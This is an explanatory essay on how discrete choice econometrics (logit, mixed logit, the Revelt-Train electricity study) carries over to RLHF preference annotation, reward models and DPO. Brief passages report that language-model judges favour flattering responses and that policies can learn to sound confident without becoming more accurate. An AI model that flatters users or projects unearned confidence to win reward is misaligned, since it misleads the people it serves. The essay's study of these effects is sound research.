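# Designed choice experiments and language-model preference annotation: which econometric lessons carry over

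## How choice experiments and preference annotation work

In a designed choice experiment, a researcher builds options from chosen attributes, such as price or travel time, and surveys people by asking them to pick one option from each of several sets. Economists, transport planners and marketing firms use the answers to estimate how much weight people give each attribute, and then to predict demand for products not yet on sale. In preference annotation, people judge which of two or more responses from a language model is better. Developers fit a model to those judgments and then train the language model to produce responses that the fitted model scores highly. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

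Choice experiments and preference annotation share an equation and a history. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, traces that history from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s, through the economist Daniel McFadden's forecast of ridership on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened, to the training of language models. The slides equate utility in choice models with reward in reinforcement learning. Econometricians have spent about fifty years learning what goes wrong when they fit this equation to people's choices and how to collect data that reduces those problems. Whether their lessons apply to annotation depends on how annotation data are produced, as well as on the shared equation.

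### Utility, noise and the logit formula

The random utility model starts with a person who faces several alternatives. The utility of alternative $j$ is

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j .$$

$V_j$ is the part of utility that the researcher models. The random term $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything else that affects the choice, such as properties the researcher left out, a passing mood or a misread line. The person picks the alternative with the highest utility. The researcher observes only that choice, so the model can only assign each alternative a probability.

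Those probabilities depend on what one assumes about $\varepsilon$. If the random terms are independent across alternatives and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution (a single-peaked curve with a long right tail), alternative $i$ wins with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}} .$$

This is the logit formula. With only two alternatives, $i$ and $k$, the person picks $i$ whenever $\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_i$ is smaller than $V_i - V_k$. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so the formula shrinks to

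$$P(i \succ k) = \sigma(V_i - V_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

When two options have equal utility, each is chosen with 50% probability. A utility gap of one raises the probability of choosing the better option to 73%, and a gap of two raises it to 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the reward-learning step of RLHF from this argument. Machine-learning researchers usually call the two-alternative case the Bradley-Terry model, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes the equivalence.

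In a choice experiment $V_j$ is normally a weighted sum of attributes, $V_j = \beta' X_j$, where $X_j$ lists the attribute levels and $\beta$ the taste coefficients. The researcher looks for the $\beta$ that makes the observed choices most probable. For a set of paired choices, with $w$ for the chosen option and $l$ for the rejected one, that means minimizing

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(\beta' X_w - \beta' X_l\big).$$

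A developer training a reward model has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and minimizes

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

The likelihood is the same, with a neural network's score $r_\theta$ replacing the weighted sum. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economists*, explicitly calls this a binary logit model.

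In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the score as a weighted sum, as in a choice experiment: $r = \eta' \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a long list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the response. If $\phi$ is held fixed, fitting the reward model is logistic regression on feature differences, a method familiar to transport economists. But the list has 768 entries in the smallest model they tabulate and 12,288 in the largest, and nobody chose what any entry stands for. Training also adjusts $\phi$ along with the weights, so a reward model estimates both the attributes and how much people care about them from the same labels, whereas a choice experiment takes the attributes as given.

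### Letting people differ

Plain logit gives everyone the same $\beta$. It also assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio $P(i)/P(k)$ equals $e^{V_i - V_k}$ whatever other options are available. Suppose an electricity market has a local utility and one unfamiliar company, and a second unfamiliar company enters. Logit predicts that the new company will take customers from the other two in proportion to their current shares, even though it resembles only the unfamiliar one. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, logit cannot make correct predictions about changed circumstances when utilities are correlated in this way.

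Mixed logit deals with both troubles by letting taste coefficients vary over people according to a distribution $g(\beta \mid \theta)$. If person $n$ makes $T$ choices and picks alternative $y_t$ in situation $t$, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$P_n = \int \left[ \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{\beta' X_{n t y_t}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta' X_{ntj}}} \right] g(\beta \mid \theta)\, d\beta .$$

The bracket holds an ordinary logit probability for each choice, all computed with the same $\beta$ because the same person made them. The integral averages over the values $\beta$ might take, since the researcher does not know this person's tastes. The researcher estimates $\theta$, which might contain the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. The integral has no closed form, so software approximates it by averaging over many random draws of $\beta$. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific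 Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, use this form and cite McFadden and Train's theorem that mixed logit, with a suitable $g$, can approximate any choice model as closely as one likes. Hensher and Greene (2001), in *The Mixed Logit Model*, however, think the model requires more information than many datasets contain. They also point out that analysts must fix the size of the random term by convention, since a large coefficient can mean either a strong taste or consistent answers.

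A latent class model replaces the smooth distribution with a small number $C$ of groups. Group $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the population and has its own coefficients $\beta_c$:

$$P_n = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{\beta_c' X_{n t y_t}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_c' X_{ntj}}} .$$

Nobody observes who belongs to which group. The data have to reveal the groups through the pattern of each person's choices.

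Researchers have applied both ideas to language models. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a latent class model to annotators' rankings, with one small add-on network per class attached to a shared base model. Within each class it uses the Plackett-Luce model, which applies logit repeatedly, first to the choice of the best response, then to the choice of the best of those left, and so on. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mixed logit in *MixDPO*. Their model combines every property of a response into one score and lets only the rater's sensitivity to that score vary. They acknowledge that this departs from economists' practice because it allows raters to disagree about how strongly quality matters but not about what it consists of.

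### An experiment on electricity suppliers

The study by Revelt and Train is an example of a designed choice experiment. Research Triangle Institute had collected the data for the Electric Power Research Institute when some American states were opening their electricity markets to competition. In each of 8 to 12 choice situations, a household read descriptions of four hypothetical suppliers and named the one it would choose. The sample had 361 customers and 4,308 choice situations, or almost twelve per customer.

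The suppliers differed in three respects, all of them stated to the respondent:

- **Price.** Some offers had a fixed price per kilowatt-hour. Others had time-of-day rates (11 cents from 8 in the morning to 8 in the evening, 5 cents at night) or seasonal rates (10 cents in summer, 8 in winter, 6 in spring and fall).
- **Contract length.** During the contract the supplier had to hold its stated price, and a customer who left early paid a penalty.
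- **Type of supplier.** The offer came from the household's local utility, from another well-known company, or from an unfamiliar one.

The researchers made the situations fairly different from one another to get as much variation as they could. Respondents answered everything in one sitting, so Revelt and Train find it reasonable to assume that a household's tastes stayed the same throughout.

They then estimated four mixed logits that differ in the assumed shape of the taste distribution. In the version with normal distributions, a price increase of one cent lowers utility by 0.857 for every household. An offer from the local utility company rather than an unfamiliar one raises utility by 2.098 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.559 across households. Dividing 2.098 by 0.857 gives the average household's willingness to pay to stay with its local company, which is a price about 2.4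 cents higher.

If two offers differ only in supplier and price, with the local utility charging 9 cents and an unfamiliar company 7, the utility gap for a household with average tastes is $2.098 - 2 \times 0.857 = 0.384$, and logit gives the local utility a 59% chance of being chosen. That chance is 24% for a household one standard deviation less attached to its local utility and 87% for one a standard deviation more attached, whereas plain logit would assign all three households the same probability.

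How much preferences vary across households can matter more than the average preference. Each extra year of contract lowers utility by 0.183 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.379, so under the assumed normal distribution about three in ten households prefer a longer contract. Revelt and Train interpret this as a desire for insurance against price rises and conclude that a market could support contracts of several lengths.

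Because the attributes have known units, the researchers could also check the estimates against facts outside the survey. In three of the four models the average household treated the time-of-day plan as equivalent to a fixed price of 9.4 to 9.7 cents. A household that uses three-quarters of its electricity by day would in fact pay 9.5 cents on that plan. The strong attachment to local utilities also fitted what had happened in California, where only 1% of residential customers had switched after two years of open access. (The study ran a simulation as well, and tested its predictions on each household's last choice, which it had kept out of the estimation.)

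Designers of such surveys try to make each choice require a trade-off. In a New Zealand experiment that Hensher and Greene describe, 274 drivers each chose a road from each of 16 sets. The roads were described by six attributes, including free-flowing travel time, curviness and toll. The designers rearranged the attribute levels until only one set contained a road that was better than the others on every attribute. Choosing such a road does not show how much a driver would pay to save time.

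### From a prompt to a trained model

The annotation pipeline took its standard shape in the work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline in detail. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface, with a cap of 200 per customer, and labelers wrote the rest. The language model then generated several responses to each prompt, and one of about 40 contractors ranked them.

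In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, reported by Liu and colleagues, a person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which is more up to date, longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice.

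InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer with an output that returns one number. They trained it with the paired logit loss given above. The labelers had instructions to work out what each prompt's writer wanted, so, unlike the electricity customers, they were choosing on someone else's behalf.

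Besides contractors, users and language models can also label responses. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers people who compare two responses to their own prompts. These users know what they wanted, and their prompts can cover subjects that hired annotators do not know, but the company cannot monitor them to keep them attentive, as it does with hired annotators. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average wins. The researchers chose to weight the four qualities equally, so analyzing the labels cannot reveal anyone's tastes beyond that choice.

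With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that assigns a probability to every response. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Without it, the policy drifts towards texts unlike any the annotators compared, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. (Machine-learning papers generally write $\beta$ for the penalty weight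 $\lambda$, but choice modellers use $\beta$ for tastes.) Ouyang and colleagues solved this optimization problem with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm shifts probability towards those that scored well.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a known result about the penalized problem. Its exact solution is

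$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda} .$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward responses. This has the shape of the logit formula again, with every possible text as an alternative and the reference model giving some of them a head start. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up over all possible responses, which is hopeless in practice. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

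$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x),$$

and the paired logit formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

$$-\sum \log \sigma\!\left( \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

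Each DPO training step raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is still a binary logit, with the policy's own log-probability ratio in place of utility, so skipping the reward model does not fix problems in what pairwise labels can reveal.

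### The two side by side

Annotation datasets differ considerably in who labelled them and what they record about the annotators. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators with demographic profiles, according to Imai and colleagues, and Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset, has 3,196. Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data came from roughly 115 crowd workers, and the release does not record which of them made which judgment. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a fourth dataset, MultiPref, in which 227 annotators labelled 10,461 pairs, with four labels per pair and an average of about 184 judgments per annotator. *ResponseRank* kept one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate ordinary practice, since developers seldom pay several people to judge the same two texts.

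| | Designed experiment (electricity study) | Preference annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Price, contract length and supplier type, which the researcher sets and states | None stated; the network computes hundreds or thousands of features from the text |
| Comparisons | Four suppliers at a time, in combinations the researcher picks to expose trade-offs | Usually two responses, four to nine for InstructGPT, as one or more models happen to generate them |
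| Information | A short description of each offer, the same for every reader | The full texts; annotators must find the relevant properties themselves, errors included |
| Choices per person | 8 to 12, all linked to the household | About 184 on average in MultiPref; often impossible to link to a person |
| Sample | 361 residential electricity customers | About 40 contractors for InstructGPT; from about 115 to over 3,000 people in the public datasets above |
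| Use of the estimate | Willingness to pay, demand forecasts, design of offers | A score that training then pushes the language model to maximize |

Annotators often make many more choices than survey respondents do, so where annotation falls short in the row on choices per person, the cause tends to be a missing identifier linking choices to annotators. The last row shows the biggest difference in purpose. An electricity supplier that misjudges customers' tastes makes a poor forecast and can correct it when the sales figures come in, whereas a reward model's mistakes become training targets, and the policy learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

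### Testing a lesson by its premises

Choice experiments and preference annotation can share a likelihood and still support different conclusions. Most of what econometricians have learned about choice data depends on how the data arose: if they arose in a certain way, an estimate has a particular meaning or is wrong in a particular way. It is therefore sensible to write each lesson as premises and a conclusion, then check which premises annotation data meet. If the data meet all of them, the lesson carries over. If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true for another reason, but choice econometrics no longer supports it, and the failed premise shows what kind of data would restore that support.

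One of the oldest lessons in the field is that choices reveal differences in utility but never its level, and it makes a convenient test case. It rests on three premises: people choose by comparing the alternatives in front of them, some part of utility may be common to every alternative in the set, and the researcher does not already know the value of any alternative in the set. Adding ten units to the utility of all four electricity suppliers, for example, leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no amount of such data can identify the level.

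Annotation data meet all three premises. The annotator compares responses to one prompt, whatever the prompt contributes is common to all of them, and the usual dataset records a winner and a loser, neither of known worth. So the lesson holds, and it applies more strongly than in the electricity study. That study uses one set of coefficients for every choice situation, so a cent has the same value in all of them. A reward model, by contrast, takes the prompt as an input, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The undetermined constant can therefore be different for every prompt.

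Rawat gives a numerical example with two options. The true rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, the reference policy picks the options 60% and 40% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Working backwards from the optimal policy, as DPO does, gives rewards of 0.239 and −1.261. The gap between them is still 1.5, but both are 0.761 lower than the true rewards. In a second example, with different rewards and a different reference policy, both are 0.101 higher.

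The unknown constant for each prompt is harmless in policy training, because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues also prove. It matters when comparing scores across prompts, for example to find the questions that a model answers badly. A response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another, and both may be poor. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average, but a single shift for the whole dataset cannot determine a separate constant for each prompt.

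The third premise indicates what a remedy would need. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique once the value of one reference action is known. Choice experiments often include roughly this kind of option. The New Zealand drivers, for example, saw the road they already used next to three hypothetical ones. An annotation task could offer a fixed fallback with every prompt, such as getting no answer. Scores would then measure how much better a response is than no answer, which is useful, although getting no answer is worse for a person on some questions than on others.

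## What counts as an attribute when the alternatives are texts

In a designed choice experiment, an attribute is a property that the researcher names in advance, can vary while the other properties stay fixed, and shows to the respondent. In the electricity survey, for example, the researchers named price as an attribute, could raise it by a cent without changing the contract length, and printed it in each offer's description. Because they name the attribute, they know which property its coefficient is a weight on. Varying it alone lets them separate its effect from those of the other attributes. Showing it means that households reacted to the same number the researchers use in their equation.

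Chatbot answers come with no list of attributes. Suppose a user who takes pills for high blood pressure asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is fifteen words long and cheerfully tells them to go ahead, which is misleading. Answer B is accurate, sober in tone and 120 words long. It explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure pills, declines to say whether this user should take it, and suggests asking a pharmacist. An annotator prefers B. The answers differ in length, tone, accuracy and refusal, and any of these differences might explain the choice.

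A researcher can name all four properties, although only length has an obvious unit. Refusal is hard to code as yes or no in B's case. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbots' guardrails, distinguishes direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information that the user cannot act on, without any phrase that signals a refusal. B has elements of several of these categories.

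Varying one property alone is much harder. Cutting B to fifteen words removes most of its explanation. Replacing its refusal with a recommendation adds a claim that could be wrong, so accuracy may change too. Tone also affects accuracy here, because a breezier medical warning understates the danger. Accuracy is easiest to vary alone when the answer depends on a single fact, such as a president's name, because swapping the name changes little else.

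An annotator can read both texts and still miss some of their properties. Anyone can see that B is longer and more sober, and an explicit refusal is easy to spot, but partial compliance can pass for a full answer. An annotator who knows no pharmacology can see only that B seems accurate, and this impression, rather than B's actual accuracy, affects the choice.

### Stated, coded and learned attributes

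In a choice experiment, price is a stated attribute because the researcher sets it and tells the respondent what it is. A coded attribute is a value that a person or program assigns to a text after it is written, such as a word count, a politeness rating, or a language model's label for which of two responses is more cautious. It has a name, but nobody varied it separately from the rest of the text, and the annotator never saw the assigned value. A learned feature is one of the numbers a reward model computes from the text. It has the same two limitations and also has no name.

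*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), which reports experiments with 547 people in total, studies both choices between options with stated attributes and choices between texts. Participants chose between a 75% chance of \$10 and various certain sums. They also described risky decisions from their own lives and rated which of two model-written replies they preferred. In an example about changing careers, one reply urges the person not to stay stuck, and the other recommends treating the change as a controlled experiment. Someone who switches from the gamble to the certain sum once it reaches \$6 has put a price on the risk. The two replies differ in boldness and in much else, and neither includes a number for how much risk it recommends.

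The meaning of a coefficient depends on whether the attribute is stated or coded. For a stated attribute, it is the change in utility from one more unit with the rest of the option unchanged. The ratio of two such coefficients is the rate at which respondents would trade one attribute for the other, which is how the electricity study arrived at 2.4 cents for staying with the local utility. For a coded attribute, the coefficient is the difference in utility between responses one unit apart on the code, after adjusting for the other codes the analyst included. It describes only the texts in the dataset, and it includes the effect of anything else that usually accompanies the coded property. For example, if sober answers tend to be the accurate ones, the coefficient on soberness will also reflect a preference for accuracy.

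The coefficient on a learned feature has no meaning by itself. For example, a network with the reward $r = 2\phi_1 + \phi_2$ could replace $\phi_1$ with $\tilde\phi_1 = \phi_1 + \phi_2$ and compute the same reward as $r = 2\tilde\phi_1 - \phi_2$. The coefficient on $\phi_2$ changes from $+1$ to $-1$, but every text keeps the same score. More generally, multiplying the features by any invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to match leaves all scores unchanged. Every version therefore predicts the same choices and fits the preference labels equally well.

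This is why nobody can read a willingness to trade accuracy for brevity off the last layer of a reward model. One can still score texts and compare the scores. Let $y_a$ be a copy of response $y$ with an error corrected, and $y_b$ a copy that is ten words shorter. The ratio

$$\frac{r(x,y_a)-r(x,y)}{r(x,y_b)-r(x,y)}$$

compares the value of the correction with the value of the cut. The unknown constant for the prompt cancels in each difference, and the unit of reward cancels in the ratio. But the result holds for this prompt and this response only, since a network may weigh brevity quite differently elsewhere, and there are many ways to take out ten words. The ratio also presupposes that each copy differs from the original in one respect, which takes some doing.

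### Extracting named features from annotation data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds coded attributes in a preference dataset without a list drawn up beforehand. A language model converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and the method takes the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses this difference into 32 numbers and learns to reconstruct the difference from them. It is limited to using an average of four of the 32 numbers per pair, which encourages each number to represent one recurring kind of difference. A number is positive when response A has more of the corresponding feature and negative when response B does.

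A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second model sees only those words and marks which response in each of 300 new pairs fits them better. The researchers keep a feature if these marks correlate significantly with its values. Finally they fit a logit for each feature $z_j$, controlling for the difference in word count $\ell_\Delta$:

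$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta).$$

They translate $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which is how much the predicted chance of being chosen rises when a response has more of the feature than a rival of equal length. Because each feature has its own regression, the ratio of two coefficients does not show how much of one feature would make up for less of the other. The features are also measured in standard deviations, so the size of a unit depends on how much the responses in a dataset vary on that feature.

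Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might have dominated those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The method is therefore of little use for studying accuracy, but it identified many attributes related to tone, format and refusal. In the table, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and the Reddit data consist of pairs of comments with their upvotes.

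| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
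| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

HH-RLHF annotators favour responses that refuse unethical requests, whereas LMArena voters penalize refusals more than anything else the method found in that dataset. Movva and colleagues examined the LMArena pairs behind this result and found that the refusal was usually appropriate and the other response often contained unsafe content. The datasets also differ in the requests people made and the models that answered, so the two groups may not have opposite tastes. Still, developers often pool such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture is fitted to conflicting preferences about refusals.

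The researchers then took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped winner and loser, and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the result. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Performance on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change detectably. The relabelling also changed LMArena's ranking of models. The ratings of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. These results show how much a named feature helps in finding the labels responsible for a behaviour. Because the labels were swapped, the reward model reflects the researchers' judgment on those pairs instead of the voters'.

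The sustainability result shows how misleading a coded attribute can be. A drop of 34 points looks like hostility to environmentalism, yet 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest a duller explanation. Someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one response recommends thrift shops because sustainability should come first. Annotators probably disliked the digression. A reward model that learns to mark down any mention of the environment would then also do so when the user has asked about it. Movva and colleagues say outright that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them. (They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal.)

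When a dataset identifies its annotators, the method can let $\beta_j$ vary across them with a normal distribution, as in mixed logit. In Community Alignment, annotators disagree most, by far, about whether responses should use prose instead of bulleted lists. The coefficient on prose has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, and an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose. Adjusting this coefficient alone for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1%.

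Movva and colleagues measured how well the named features predict people's choices, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the datasets, the features scored 0.672 and a conventional reward model scored 0.766. The two were nearly level on LMArena, at 0.700 and 0.716, but far apart on HH-RLHF, at 0.587 and 0.789, so the named features leave out most of what predicts a choice in HH-RLHF. The researchers also compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written. The explanation matched at least one of the features active in the pair of responses in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

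### Letting people correct the inferences

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) begins with the problem that many explanations can fit the same choices. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and does not care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. A logit fitted to embeddings lacks the background knowledge to rule out the second explanation. In the paper's experiments, with 20 choices and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the coefficients can move in at least 4,076 independent directions without changing any fitted probability.

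Their remedy is to have a language model write plausible reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. The model then condenses these reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films, and judges which of two options scores higher on each. They use those judgments to find the direction in the embedding that best matches each dimension. They collect these directions in a matrix $V$, replace the difference $\delta$ between two options with the much shorter list $V'\delta$, and fit the logit to that list.

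Since every coefficient now has a name, the software can state its inferences in words. After a choice, it might suggest that the person likes suspense. The person can confirm or delete the statement or, in another version of the task, change "like" to "indifferent". The software then uses the correction as prior information in its estimate.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Using the named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting participants confirm or delete statements added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not help for films (−0.7). The film participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections. People can therefore prefer a description that predicts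 their choices no better than the alternative, so a developer cannot use endorsement to test whether a coefficient is right.

The researchers also found dimensions for chatbot responses, among them conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, but did not test them in an experiment with people. The fifteen dimensions cover 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 14.6% to 17.2% in the other domains, and they overlap more. Low coverage does not necessarily mean poor prediction, because the calculation compares texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Much of the variation may be subject matter, which two answers to the same prompt share. The overlap is a bigger worry, because if clear answers are usually structured, an analyst cannot easily separate a preference for clarity from one for structure.

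### Editing one property at a time

One way to isolate the effect of a property is to change only that property in a response and have people choose between the two versions. If nothing else differs, the choice can only be about that property. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls such perfect edits intractable for text and instead uses a language model to rewrite responses, with instructions to change as little else as possible.

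Even with such instructions, the rewriting model changes other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show this with a deliberately silly attribute, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They put typos into the reviews that did and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them so that they did not. The model complied and also corrected the typos. In one example a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if an opening vowel cost two points. The researchers' solution is to have the model rewrite the rewrite, restoring the vowel, and to compare the two rewritten versions:

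$$r\big(\text{rewritten twice, vowel restored}\big) - r\big(\text{rewritten once, vowel removed}\big).$$

Both versions are now free of typos, both score −5.6, and the estimated effect of the vowel is zero, as it should be.

The correction assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the edit. This assumption would fail if a model padded answers when making them cautious and trimmed them when making them confident. The correction also assumes that the side effects add to the reward without interacting with the property under study. When both assumptions hold, the correction can make a large difference. Reber and colleagues found that simply comparing long responses with short ones greatly overstates how much several leading reward models favour length.

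Those tests involved only reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to make pairs for people to judge, with edited versions that were longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each property, the study collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Across all five properties, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The language-model judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The models differed least from people on lists, which people also liked.

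With only 100 pairs per property, a human preference rate near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The difference on flattery is well above that.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the edited pairs with ordinary annotation data. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when its rival had none. On the edited pairs, people chose jargon less often than this, and they chose lists considerably more often than in the training data. One possible reason is that jargon in ordinary responses tends to occur with things people like, such as detail, so the coded attribute includes their effect. But an edit that isolates a property also makes it stand out, and people may then react to something they would hardly notice in normal reading, in which case controlled pairs would exaggerate the property's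 effect. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The edits also sometimes change more than the intended attribute. In the sample pair for length, the short version says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol, and recommends thirty minutes of exercise a day. A reader who prefers the long version may want the added information rather than the length.

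The researchers then trained the reward models on artificial pairs in which the losing response had been given more of the unwanted property. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models had been close to human preferences beforehand. No annotator had judged the artificial pairs. The researchers labelled them on the view that these properties are flaws, but most people don't consider lists a flaw.

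Pairs that differ in one property also don't show how people trade one property for another, because annotators never have to give up one to get the other. In a choice like those the New Zealand drivers faced, an annotator would choose between a short answer with a small error and a long answer without the error. To learn how many extra words people will accept to avoid the error, a researcher would have to vary both properties across many such pairs.

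### What readers infer from an edit

Even a perfect edit can change what readers believe about the parts that stayed the same. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) demonstrates this with 3,080 Americans who read about a country developing nuclear weapons, randomly described as a democracy or not. Respondents then answered questions about ten other features of the country, such as its religion, wealth and trade with the United States. In the basic version, the two groups gave different answers about all ten, so anyone who supported an attack on the non-democracy might have been reacting to its supposed religion or alliances. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the description itself prompts the inference.

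Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to think in the abstract had little effect. Stating more details about the country helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with the rest. This limit matters for conjoint studies, which vary many stated attributes at once, because Dafoe and colleagues treat them as an elaborate version of the same remedy. A story in which chance decided the outcome worked best. In it, an assassin's bullet either kills the president and the army takes over, or only wounds him and democracy survives.

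Readers of chatbot answers can draw inferences of the same kind. If an editor removes the hedges from answer B without changing any facts, a reader may conclude that a better-informed source wrote it. This is harmless for predicting which text people will pick, because the inference is part of how the text affects their choice. It becomes a problem when a developer trains a model on those choices. The model can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate, even though readers may have preferred confident answers because they assumed the source was better informed.

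An annotation task could try versions of the survey remedies. Telling annotators that an expert has checked both answers would deal only with inferences about accuracy. Telling them that a coin toss decided which answer got the confident wording would be closer to the assassination story, but it might not work completely. When Dafoe and colleagues had a lottery allocate places in a company's day-care centre, winners and losers still formed somewhat different views of the company.

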